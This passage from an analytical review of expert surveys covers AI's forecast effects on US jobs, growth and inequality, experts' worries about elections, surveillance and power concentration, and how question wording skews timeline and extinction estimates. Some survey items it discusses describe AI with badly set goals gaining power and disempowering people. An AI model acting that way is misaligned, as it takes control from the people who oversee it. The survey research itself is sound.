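Wages and inequality can also change independently of employment. Average pay may rise while employment falls, if AI makes the remaining workers more productive. Everyone may keep a job while the owners of AI companies take most of the gains. The 7% of researchers who named jobs as their main worry in the UCL survey could have had any of these outcomes in mind. The date AI Impacts respondents gave for full automation of labour (2116 in the 2023 round, according to Sarma and colleagues) doesn't indicate which of them would happen.

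### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers came from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and economists and AI specialists earned $100 an hour.

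The answers are therefore more considered than those in a mass survey, but only 147 (3%) of the 4,866 economists and AI specialists the team contacted finished. The team kept 121 after removing those who didn't meet its criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, describes the 69 economists as "leading". Only two of them were among those the team had invited because they were well known, and 37% had published in one of the discipline's top five journals. The team gave more weight to economists whose experience level or region was underrepresented, but this can't correct for whatever makes a person willing to spend eight hours on the subject.

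Each participant assigned probabilities totaling 100% to three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person, but AI needn't be widely used for it.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student; does half of one-day freelance programming jobs; unloads dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% |
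| Moderate | Does almost all five-day freelance programming jobs; drives taxis anywhere a person can; runs laboratories that rapidly improve solar cells | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% |
| Rapid | Surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including all freelance programmers and paralegals; cuts years of research to months or days; assists in any home or factory | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% |

These averages are similar, although people often describe economists as sceptics and AI specialists as enthusiasts. The differences within each group are much larger. A quarter of the economists put the chance of slow progress at 17% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

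### Forecasts with an "if"

Participants also made unconditional economic forecasts, which were what they expected after taking every possibility into account, and conditional forecasts, which were what they expected if a particular scenario came true.

The distinction helps show what forecasters disagree about. Two economists might both expect participation of 55% if AI progress is rapid and 60% if it isn't. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 60%, their overall forecasts are 59.5% and 57%. The difference comes entirely from their views on AI, not economics, but a reader who saw only the overall forecasts couldn't tell.

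The next table gives the median forecasts for 2050, first overall and then if progress by 2030 is rapid.

| Measure (US) | Recent level | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-force participation | 62.6% | 58.3%; 55.0% if rapid | 59.7%; 54.0% if rapid | 58.2%; 54.6% if rapid |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5%; 6% if rapid | 5%; 8% if rapid | 5%; 5.7% if rapid |
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5%; 3.5% if rapid | 3.0%; 5.3% if rapid | 2.5%; 4.0% if rapid |
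| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75%; 80% if rapid | 75%; 80% if rapid | 74.5%; 75% if rapid |

The changes economists forecast if AI progresses rapidly are large by recent standards but have precedents. Labor force participation was last below 60% for a whole year in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid work, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the wealth in 1939. No median forecast comes near the 30% annual growth that some writers on advanced AI have discussed.

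The economists also expected workers to get a smaller share of a larger economy. If progress is rapid, they expected the share of business output that goes to pay to fall from about 55% today to 45% in 2050, compared with 50% in their overall forecast. But Karger and colleagues calculate from the growth forecasts that the economy would be worth $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario and $43.7 trillion otherwise. Applying the pay shares to those figures gives total pay of $24.6 trillion with rapid AI and $21.9 trillion otherwise, a difference of about 13%, and fewer people would share the larger amount. This is a rough estimate, because the pay share leaves out farms and government, and a higher average could hide falling wages for many. Still, an economist can consistently expect rapid AI to reduce employment, raise average pay and increase inequality.

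### Combining the probabilities

Someone's overall forecast should equal her conditional forecasts, each multiplied by the probability of its scenario and then added up. The economists' median forecasts of participation in 2050 were 59.2% after slow progress, 57.0% after moderate progress and 55.0% after rapid progress. With their average probabilities, this gives:

0.386 × 59.2 + 0.474 × 57.0 + 0.140 × 55.0 = 57.6

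They actually forecast 58.3%. The rule holds exactly only for one person's averages, and these figures are medians and means from a whole group, so a gap of 0.7 points doesn't show that their reasoning was inconsistent. The same calculation for 2030 gives 60.8%, and they forecast 61.0%.

Rapid progress hardly affects the overall forecast because economists give it only a 14% chance. It would lower labor force participation by about three percentage points compared with the other two scenarios, so at that probability it takes only about 0.4 points off the overall forecast. A journalist could therefore correctly report from this study either that economists expect little disruption or that they think rapid AI progress would push millions out of work.

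The 4.2-point gap in participation between the slow and rapid forecasts amounts to roughly 11 million of the about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over. Karger and colleagues round this to 10 million "lost jobs", but strictly these are people who would neither have a job nor be looking for one. That is a threat only if they need the work, and some might have left by choice. A few respondents expected AI to make people rich enough to stop working. The economists also estimated that a basic income of $1,000 a month would by itself lower participation by two points in 2030, almost as much as the 2.2-point gap between slow and rapid AI in that year.

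Even the forecast for slow AI progress is pessimistic at 59.2%, about three points below the 62.1% that the Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for the US legislature, expects for the late 2040s. The economists may expect the population to age faster, or they may think that even slow AI progress will displace some workers.

### Where the economists disagree

Cunningham argued in a 2025 economic analysis that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, not about what it would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues found the opposite when they broke down the variance in the economists' forecasts of participation in 2050. Disagreement about the effects of a given scenario accounted for about 40% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.2%. Most of the rest was individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

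The conditional forecasts explain why the second figure is so small. If an economist shares the typical view of the effects of rapid progress, giving it a 20% chance instead of 7% lowers her overall forecast by only about 0.4 percentage points. But the middle half of the economists put participation after rapid progress between 50% and 60%. People who agreed about AI progress still disagreed about how quickly firms would adopt AI and whether new jobs would replace the old ones.

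The timing of the questions weakens this result somewhat. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 but don't cover the next twenty years. Two economists who both imagine rapid progress by 2030 may imagine very different machines in 2050, and that difference would appear in the calculation as a disagreement about economics. The forecasts for 2030 are also mistimed, because they are for the beginning of the year, up to twelve months before the abilities in the scenario have to exist. Karger and colleagues note that people may have pictured different machines from the same description, though they think this had little effect.

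The economists expected much more capable AI to add only modestly to economic growth, and the reason they gave most often was slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to make a measurable difference to productivity, and power stations and data centres take years to build. For labour force participation, the economists gave most weight to two opposing forces: AI replacing workers, and workers moving into other occupations, including new ones. Karger and colleagues concede that participants may have relied too heavily on the past, because the survey showed charts of historical data beside the questions.

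Many of the economists also disagreed with the common public view of which workers are at risk. More than half expected most kinds of manual and industrial work to shrink by 2030, but they were more evenly split on office jobs. They expected fewer jobs for clerks and more for carers and health workers. Their answers did not correlate with a standard measure of which occupations language models can speed up, so if they are right, the jobs that AI helps with most won't necessarily be the ones that disappear.

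Forecasts of disaster were rare. The economists' combined ranges imply about a 14% chance that participation in 2050 will be below 45% if AI progress is rapid. They also gave rapid progress a 14% chance, so the chance of both is about 2%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20% within five years. Even assuming rapid progress, the typical economist gave only about a one-in-ten chance that unemployment would reach 10% by 2030, and the typical AI specialist gave only a slightly higher chance.

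Computer scientists may be more pessimistic than economists. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, answered a shorter version of the survey in February and March 2026. If progress is rapid, its 51 computer scientists expected labor force participation of 50% in 2050, and a quarter of them expected 30% or less. LEAP's economists had a median forecast of 55%, the same as in the main study, but their median probability of rapid progress was 20%, compared with 10% in the main study. The two groups of economists were different people, so opinion may not have changed over the winter.

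The Clark Center, which polls prominent US economists, asked in 2025 whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most agreed that it would raise productivity but weren't sure by how much. The poll is a useful supplement to the longer study, in which few famous economists took part.

### Experts' hopes and the public's fears

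Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and, separately, 1,013 AI experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public (*AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows*, 2025). Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts.

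McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found in a Pew Research Center study that the experts were also far more positive than the public about jobs, although male experts were more optimistic than female experts. But few experts or members of the public thought AI would be good for elections.

In the study by Karger and colleagues, the public made slightly milder forecasts than the economists. The median member of the public expected labor force participation of 58% in 2050 if progress is rapid, three points above the economists' figure. Surveys that suggest the public is much more pessimistic than experts used different samples, whereas Karger and colleagues recruited their public from an online platform and showed them historical data. The questions also differed, and a person can fear for her own job, or dislike what AI will do to it, and still expect the national figures to stay fairly steady.

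People who make similar forecasts can also want different policies. In the same study, 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14% of the economists. Among the economists, 72% supported paying for retraining.

### What the employment figures show so far

The best-known evidence of job losses concerns young Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to that of other workers since generative AI came into wide use. A more recent Stanford figure, which Natalie Foster cited, is 19%. If employment fell by 6% in exposed jobs and grew by 8% elsewhere, the relative decline would be 13%, so the figure isn't the share of young people who lost their jobs.

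Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark. If AI had caused it, one would expect a strong link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI, but the link was not strong. Karger and colleagues, who review this research, suggest that wider changes in demand or in the supply of workers may be responsible. The Danish result doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because a firm might stop hiring juniors if it expects to use AI soon or is losing customers to a competitor that already uses it.

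Other data suggest that any effect is still narrow. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the United States had stayed broadly stable. Davis found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there hadn't fallen. All of this fits the economists' overall forecast for 2030. It would also fit the early stage of a much larger change, because when these researchers collected their data, AI could not yet do what the rapid scenario describes.

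Records that follow the same workers and employers over several years could settle the argument over whether AI is hurting young people's job prospects. They would show whether firms that adopt AI cut junior hiring more than similar firms that don't, and whether the applicants those firms turn away find other work at comparable pay.

Total labor force participation is a poor test of the wider disagreement about AI's effect on jobs because it also falls as the population ages. Participation among people aged 25 to 54 would be a better test, since few of them have retired, but it would have to be read alongside a measure of how much people use AI. The economists expected generative AI to assist about 10% of US working hours in 2030, or 24% if progress is rapid, up from roughly 3% in 2024. Steady employment would be good evidence for small effects if the share reaches a quarter, but weak evidence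 about the effects of rapid AI progress if it stays near a tenth.

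## What experts expect for elections, information and political power

Expectations about politics are harder to check than expectations about jobs, because governments publish monthly figures for employment but not for political harm. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of AI researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other danger listed. But surveys tend to combine false information with other political threats, and a country could suffer from one without the others.

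### Threats that need different remedies

Someone could spread false information by publishing a faked recording of a candidate taking a bribe, and some voters would believe it. AI can also be used to manipulate opinion without lying. A campaign could send each voter whichever true story is most likely to make her angry or keep her at home, and fact-checkers couldn't correct it because it would be true.

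An authoritarian ruler can control people without persuading or deceiving them. If he uses computers to read every message and recognise every face at a protest, he can find and punish opponents. He also needs fewer police officers and informers, who might one day refuse his orders.

Power can concentrate even in a democracy without censorship or fake videos, if one company or ministry controls AI systems everyone else depends on. A country with honest newspapers and fair elections could still face a war in which AI chooses the targets.

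A remedy for one of these threats can make another worse. A law requiring all social media users to prove their identity would reduce the number of fake accounts, but it would also give a future authoritarian government a way to identify its critics. Hearing that experts are worried about AI and democracy is therefore of little use to a legislator who doesn't know which threat the experts mean.

### The AI Impacts ratings

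Respondents rated whether each of AI Impacts' eleven scenarios deserved no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The table follows the order in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), the journal version of the results, which starts with the scenario that the largest number of respondents rated "extreme". The 2024 figures come from Portfolio.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern, 2023 | Same, 2024 |
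|---|---|---|
| AI makes false information, such as deepfakes, easy to spread | 86% | 83% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| Authoritarian rulers control their population with AI | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality by benefiting certain people | 71% | 69–72% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
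| Biased AI makes existing injustice worse | Above 30% | – |
| A powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | Above 30% | 43% |
| People see less of one another because they spend time with AI | Above 30% | – |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | Above 30% | – |
| AI with the wrong goals gains power and reduces people's role in decisions | Above 30% | 46% |
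| Near-full automation makes it hard to find meaning in life | Above 30% | – |

A dash marks a figure that Portfolio doesn't give, and "69–72%" is the range it gives for three scenarios together.

The three clearly political scenarios rank highest. The ratings don't include probabilities, and the thirty-year window is too wide to show when respondents expect a scenario to happen. The top scenario has arguably come true already, since AI makes deepfakes easy to produce, while an AI with badly set goals may never cause a catastrophe. The 40-point gap between these two scenarios in 2024 may therefore reflect how certain people are more than how much damage they expect.

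The commentator thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found the 2023 ratings hard to reconcile with the same survey's estimates for extinction. He said that if he gave extinction a 10% chance, he would call his concern "extreme". The 2024 answers show the same tension. If the people who answered the two questions were alike, at least 8% of respondents (51% minus 43%) gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of 10% or more but had little or no concern about an AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. Some of them may expect the disaster after the thirty years, or expect people to cause it by misusing AI. Others probably didn't connect the two questions.

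AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in October 2023 and again in December 2024. India, the United Kingdom and the United States all held national elections in between, so comparing the two rounds gives a rough test of how elections affected researchers' opinions. Concern about false information fell by three points and concern about manipulated opinion by two, but chance alone could produce a difference of about three points in samples of this size. The elections don't seem to have reassured researchers or alarmed them further, though one election shouldn't much change answers to a question about the next thirty years.

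It's also unclear how much weight to give AI researchers' opinions about politics. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack expertise in the "non-technical factors" that influence how AI develops. An AI researcher knows how cheaply a convincing fake video can be made, but a political scientist or campaign manager is better placed to judge whether it would change anyone's vote.

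### Elections, war and what the list leaves out

None of the eleven scenarios mentions elections or war. A respondent who feared a stolen election could express that fear only through the items on false information and opinion, and one who feared a war fought with AI had no obvious item to choose. Respondents could add their own scenario under "other", but only 115 did.

For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (2024), a team at Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center canvassed hundreds of technology experts in late 2023 and surveyed the American public separately. A large share of both groups were concerned about AI's effect on politics and elections. McClain and colleagues at Pew likewise found that few experts thought AI would be good for elections. Only the experts were asked about warfighting, and 61% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on it by 2040,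 while 14% expected a positive one. A "negative effect" could mean more wars, deadlier ones or soldiers losing control of their weapons, so the result doesn't show what the experts expect to happen.

The same experts were more hopeful than the public that AI would help people find accurate information from sources they trust. This is compatible with the 86% in the AI Impacts survey, because AI could fill the internet with fakes and also give anyone who wants the truth a better way to look for it. In that case the harm would fall mainly on people who don't check, or who no longer believe the answer when they do. The canvassing is nearly three years old, and its participants weren't a random sample, so it is better evidence of the range of worries than of how common each one is.

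### Who would control the most capable systems

The AI Impacts list has no item on a company or government gaining too much power through AI. But in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT Delphi study, this was one of the five risks that the expert panel gave more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions. That estimate doesn't show how a technology company could gain political power.

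In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), asking what would happen if AI systems took over the work of developing better AI. Twenty named such automation among the most severe and urgent risks. One feared a "winner-take-all" contest, in which the first developer to automate its research gains permanent control over the future of AI.

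Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI starts doing research ten times as fast as its staff did. When the rival reaches that point, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the rival then speeds up equally, it stays only six months behind on the calendar. Whether the lead becomes permanent depends on what the leader can do with that advantage in six months, such as buying up the supply of chips or breaking into the rival's computers.

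The whole argument depends on research speeding up that much. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 299 people judged an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was that it had about an even chance of being broadly correct, the same as in 2016 and 2022. In a separate question, the typical respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty. If the speed-up took decades, rivals and governments would have far longer to react.

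Sixteen of the 25 transcripts from Field and colleagues' interviews contain technical objections to explosive growth, most often that computing power would run short. Since 20 people ranked automated research among the worst risks, at least 11 must have held both views. The two are compatible, because a person can doubt that something will happen and still think it would be disastrous.

In their abstract, Field and colleagues write that participants raised power concentration and secret progress more often than any other concern. This is hard to reconcile with their own counts, which show power concentration coming up in only six transcripts. In 18, participants worried that automated research would make all the other dangers of AI worse, and in 17 that society couldn't adapt in time. These counts aren't directly comparable, though, because one of the scripted questions asked whether automated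 research would amplify other risks, while none mentioned concentrated power. The participants who feared concentrated power may have brought it up themselves.

### Progress behind closed doors

Secrecy matters politically because voters, courts and regulators can't restrain a power they don't know about. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use. The results section shows more disagreement. Of the 20 who took a clear position, 10 expected companies to keep such models to themselves, four expected companies to release them publicly, and six gave mixed answers. The 17 may include people who expected companies to sell a weaker version and keep the best one.

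Those who expected secrecy thought a company wouldn't want to give rivals the tool that kept it ahead. They also thought it would have to divide limited computing power between customers and its own research. One former employee of a leading AI company guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case renting that computing power to the public would be a waste.

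A startup founder replied that such people overlook how AI companies fund themselves. The companies have to raise tens of billions of dollars and show investors growing revenue, which they can't do with a product they don't sell. Others thought secrets would leak through spies or staff who change jobs, or that the government would step in. One researcher at a leading company expected the FBI to raid any laboratory that tried to keep such a system hidden. A raid would end the company's control, but it would transfer the power to the state rather than spread it.

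The researchers disagreed about "red lines", limits on AI that would trigger a strong response if a developer crossed them. Some pointed out that enforcing a ban on self-improving AI would probably require authoritarian control or an unjustifiable amount of surveillance. Governments might then reduce the danger from runaway AI by building the kind of state control that worried 73% of the AI Impacts respondents in 2023. Several preferred requiring companies to tell the authorities how far they had automated their research and which systems they were using internally. This requires less of the state, but it works only if companies report honestly or someone can check their reports.

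The 25 researchers weren't a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182, and ten of those who agreed came through personal contacts and recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company. Those still at one mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some sceptics in the study noted that the companies gain from exaggerating what their technology can do. Field alone sorted the answers into themes, so nobody has checked whether a second reader would have counted the same number of mentions of concentrated power.

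### What one election can show

People who worry about AI and elections often imagine a single event, such as a fake recording that appears two days before the vote and changes the result. Suppose the recording reaches 100,000 people in an election with a million voters, and persuades 1% of those it reaches to switch from one candidate to the other. Those 1,000 votes would change the margin by 2,000, or 0.2 percentage points, which is enough to decide only a very close race.

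An ordinary opinion poll has a margin of error of around three points, so it couldn't detect a change that small. A fake might have tipped an election even if there was no obvious AI scandal. Widespread fakes might also have changed nothing, because most people who share a damaging video about a politician already dislike him. The number of deepfakes therefore shows how much false material people make, but is a poor guide to its effect.

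Those who expect slower damage also argue that a public that has seen hundreds of fakes may stop believing real recordings, and a politician caught on tape can then claim that AI made the recording. A few companies could also come to control the systems that most people use to find out about the candidates, and no one would learn this from the vote count. These changes could build up over ten years of apparently normal elections.

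The reply is reasonable, but it makes the fear harder to test. Elections can't test it if a disrupted one counts as evidence of the danger and a quiet one doesn't count against it. Anyone who predicts slow damage needs to say what else should change, and by how much.

### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The best evidence on whether AI can manipulate voters would come from campaigns that send AI-written personal messages to randomly chosen districts and ordinary leaflets to the rest. Comparing turnout and results across many districts could reveal effects that a poll would miss. If the difference stayed near zero over several elections while the technology improved, the fear that AI can steer voters at will would look much less plausible.

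To measure loss of trust, researchers have to test people with real recordings as well as fake ones. Suppose people judge 50 of each. In the first year they accept 45 of the real recordings and 20 of the fakes, so they judge 75 of the 100 correctly. Five years later they accept 30 of the real ones and 5 of the fakes. They still judge 75 correctly, and a study that used only fakes would show a big improvement. But they now reject 20 real recordings instead of 5, which is the damage that pessimists predict. To show that AI was responsible, researchers would also have to compare places where people often encounter AI-made material with places where they seldom do.

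Researchers could test whether AI strengthens authoritarian control by comparing governments that buy AI surveillance with similar ones that haven't yet. More arrests before planned protests, followed by fewer protests, would support the fear that it does. A drop in protests wouldn't be enough on its own, because people also protest less when they are content.

Concentration of power may be the easiest of these threats to track, if companies have to disclose enough. Regulators could record how long rivals take to match the leading system, how far the best internal system is ahead of the best one on sale, and what share of the world's AI chips the few largest owners control. If rivals keep catching up within months and customers can buy systems nearly as good as the best in existence, a permanent winner is unlikely. Researchers who fear a permanent winner would have strong evidence if one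 company's lead grew from months to years and it stopped selling its best systems.

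## How wording and answer format change the answers

Surveys disagree partly because their questionnaires differ. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at all work by 2047 when the question mentioned tasks, and by 2116 when it mentioned occupations. Psychologists call this a framing effect, meaning that people's answers about the same subject change with how the question is asked.

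The AI Impacts surveys are useful for studying such effects because the team gives different versions of many questions to randomly chosen groups. Large random groups should hold nearly the same opinions on average, so a big gap between their answers has to come from the questions.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asks one group when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that machines can outperform people at every task. It asks another group when full automation of labour will be feasible, meaning that machines can outperform people in every occupation. It tells both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

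In every round, respondents predicted that full automation of labour would arrive decades after HLMI, although it should arrive no later. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines did every task in a hospital better and more cheaply than the staff, they could also do a surgeon's job, including deciding what to do next. Full automation of labour could arrive before HLMI, because people do some tasks that belong to no occupation.

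| Round | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for 2024 come from Portfolio and the others from Grace and colleagues.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities, including the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expect to be among the last that machines could do. In 2023 they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by science. Someone who has just thought of the job that seems hardest to automate may well choose a later date than someone who reads only the abstract words "every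 task".

The word "occupation" may also remind respondents of physical work in a way that "task" doesn't, and some may give the date when firms will use the machines, despite the instruction. Even Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed these forecasts professionally, made this mistake when they described full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Only the HLMI group has to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", but this can hardly explain the 69-year gap by itself unless many respondents think a collapse of scientific research is likely.

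Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that respondents split into two large groups on full automation of labour. One group thinks it will almost certainly be feasible by 2100, and the other gives that almost no chance. The published date of 2116 falls between the two groups, so it describes few people's opinions well. The HLMI answers don't split in this way. The split could arise because some people were answering about feasibility and others about adoption, or because they disagree about what machines will be able to do.

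Some evidence suggests that the HLMI date is closer to what researchers believe about the technology. AI Impacts also asked them how far their own area of AI had advanced toward human-level performance since they started working in it. According to Grace and colleagues, the median area would reach that level in 19 years if progress continued at the same rate. That is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation of labour. But the calculation relies on researchers' impressions of past progress, and some areas will take much longer than the median.

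Articles that give a date from the survey mostly give only the earlier one. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the date for full automation of labour. He recommends combining the two sets of answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, an even chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. A single forecast would stop people from choosing whichever date suits their argument. However, 2073 is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right, and it hides how much the wording matters. An article about jobs should give both dates, because the later one, which is usually left out, comes from the question about jobs.

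### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also splits its respondents between two answer formats. In the "fixed-probabilities" format, they say how many years it will take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the "fixed-years" format, they say how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for full automation of labour). Someone with settled beliefs should give matching answers in both formats, but the median answers from 2023, which Adamczewski published before any curve-fitting, don't match.

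| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| How likely within 10 years? | 10% | 0% |
| How likely within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| How likely within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation)? | 50% | 10% |
| How many years until it is 10% likely? | 5 | 40 |
| How many years until it is 50% likely? | 20 | 70 |
| How many years until it is 90% likely? | 50 | 100 |

The typical respondent asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The typical respondent asked for a probability gave it only a 30% chance by then, and reached 50% only when asked about 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The 50% date was then about 2040 (17 years away) for the year format and about 2057 (34 years away) for the probability format. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

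This 17-year effect is larger than the 13-year drop in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023. Many people took that drop as a sign that researchers had changed their minds about AI, and they were probably right, because AI Impacts used both formats in both rounds. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

Nobody has established why the two formats produce different forecasts. The fixed-probabilities format may make forecasts too early, because everyone has to name a year by which the milestone is 90% likely. A researcher who sees a 30% chance that HLMI will never exist cannot truthfully name one, so she must either write a very distant year or ignore her doubt. Some respondents did give extremely large numbers, and the mean wait for a 90% chance of full automation of labour was about a million years. The fixed-years format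 may make forecasts too late, because respondents with no clear opinion may treat the years on offer as a scale and give the last one a middling probability just because it is last.

Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The gap between tasks and occupations appears in both halves of the table, so the choice of format doesn't explain it.

### Three wordings of the extinction question

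The three wordings of the extinction-or-disempowerment question also went to random groups of respondents. In the general version, the cause is "future AI advances". In another, it is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds a 100-year limit to the general version.

| Wording | 2022: people, median, mean | 2023: people, median, mean | At least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
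| Future AI advances | 149; 5%; 15.7% | 1,321; 5%; 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 162; 10%; 20.5% | 661; 10%; 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | – | 655; 5%; 14.4% | 41% |

Adding a deadline lowered the answers, as it should, because it excludes disasters more than 100 years away. Naming loss of control as the cause should also have lowered them, because that is only one way AI advances could cause human extinction. They could also help a terrorist design a virus, for instance. If loss of control had a 10% chance of ending humanity and all other AI-related causes together added 3%, the general answer would have to be 13%. In both years, the respondents instead gave the narrower event the higher probability.

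The two groups' medians are inconsistent with each other, although no individual contradicted herself, since each person saw only one wording. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce the four-point gap between 47% and 51% about one time in ten, but the same thing happened in 2022, so the effect is probably real. It is much smaller than the difference between the medians, because 47% is just below half the group and 51% is just above it.

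Naming a cause can raise an estimate by making the event easier to imagine. A traveller guessing the chance that her flight will be cancelled may think of nothing in particular and give a low number. If asked about a cancellation because of snow, she may remember a night at a snowed-in airport and give a higher number, although snow is only one reason for cancelling flights. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Researchers who read "future AI advances" may likewise think of better translation software before disaster, while "inability to control" describes the beginning of a disaster.

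Another explanation is that some respondents took the loss of control for granted. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 30% chance that people lose control of AI, and a 40% chance that this loss would then lead to extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts wanted the chance of both happening, which is 12%. If she assumed that people had already lost control, she would answer 40%.

In 2023, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9% with the five-outcome wording, compared with 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment with the general wording. This is also puzzling, because respondents given the five-outcome wording had to assume that HLMI will exist, which should make an AI disaster more likely, and "extremely bad" seems at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment. Seeing the good outcomes on the same page may have reminded respondents of other possibilities. Some may also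 think that permanent disempowerment would be bad without being extremely bad. But in 2022 the two means were almost the same, at 14% and 15.7%, so neither explanation accounts for both years.

### Percentages, odds and lightning

The largest framing effect on estimates of extinction comes from an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023, which Katja Grace describes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The institute first showed respondents the chances of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike. It then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those the same people gave without this preparation. A drop of six full orders of magnitude would turn an estimate of 5% into one in 20 million.

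Asking for a percentage encourages people to answer in whole numbers, the smallest of which above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks an event is very unlikely but possible might write 1% or 5% without meaning that it would happen once in every hundred or every twenty such cases. The "1 in X" format makes it easier to give smaller probabilities, since a million is as easy to write as a hundred.

The lightning example could distort answers in the other direction, because a respondent with no number in mind may start from odds of one in hundreds of thousands. The institute changed both the answer format and the examples, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. It also can't show which answers are better. People who give 5% in one format and one in 20 million in another may not have had any particular probability in mind until someone asked.

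Grace doubts that the experiment undermines the AI Impacts results. She points out that somebody who believes the chance is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to write a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good argument about people who already have a tiny number in mind, but it is weaker for people who only feel that extinction is unlikely, because they could easily choose 5% to express that.

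She also argues that even if 5% stood for almost nothing, many researchers wrote 10%, 25% or 50%, and it would be strange if they had all meant minuscule chances too. This argument supports the mean better than the median. In 2023, 53% of those who got the general wording gave less than 10%. If their answers averaged 3% but all meant zero, the mean would fall only from 16.2% to about 14.6%, while the median would fall from 5% to zero.

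Grace adds that, as far as she knows, only one team has seen the effect, and that it might not appear among people with mathematical training. If careful thought led people to the lower numbers, she would expect researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI to give lower estimates, but theirs are similar or somewhat higher. However, people who already fear AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, and that thinking doesn't necessarily include comparing the danger with lightning. Until someone repeats the experiment with AI researchers, the 5% is good evidence that typical respondents wouldn't dismiss the danger, but weak evidence that they believe its probability is one in twenty.

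### Round numbers and bins

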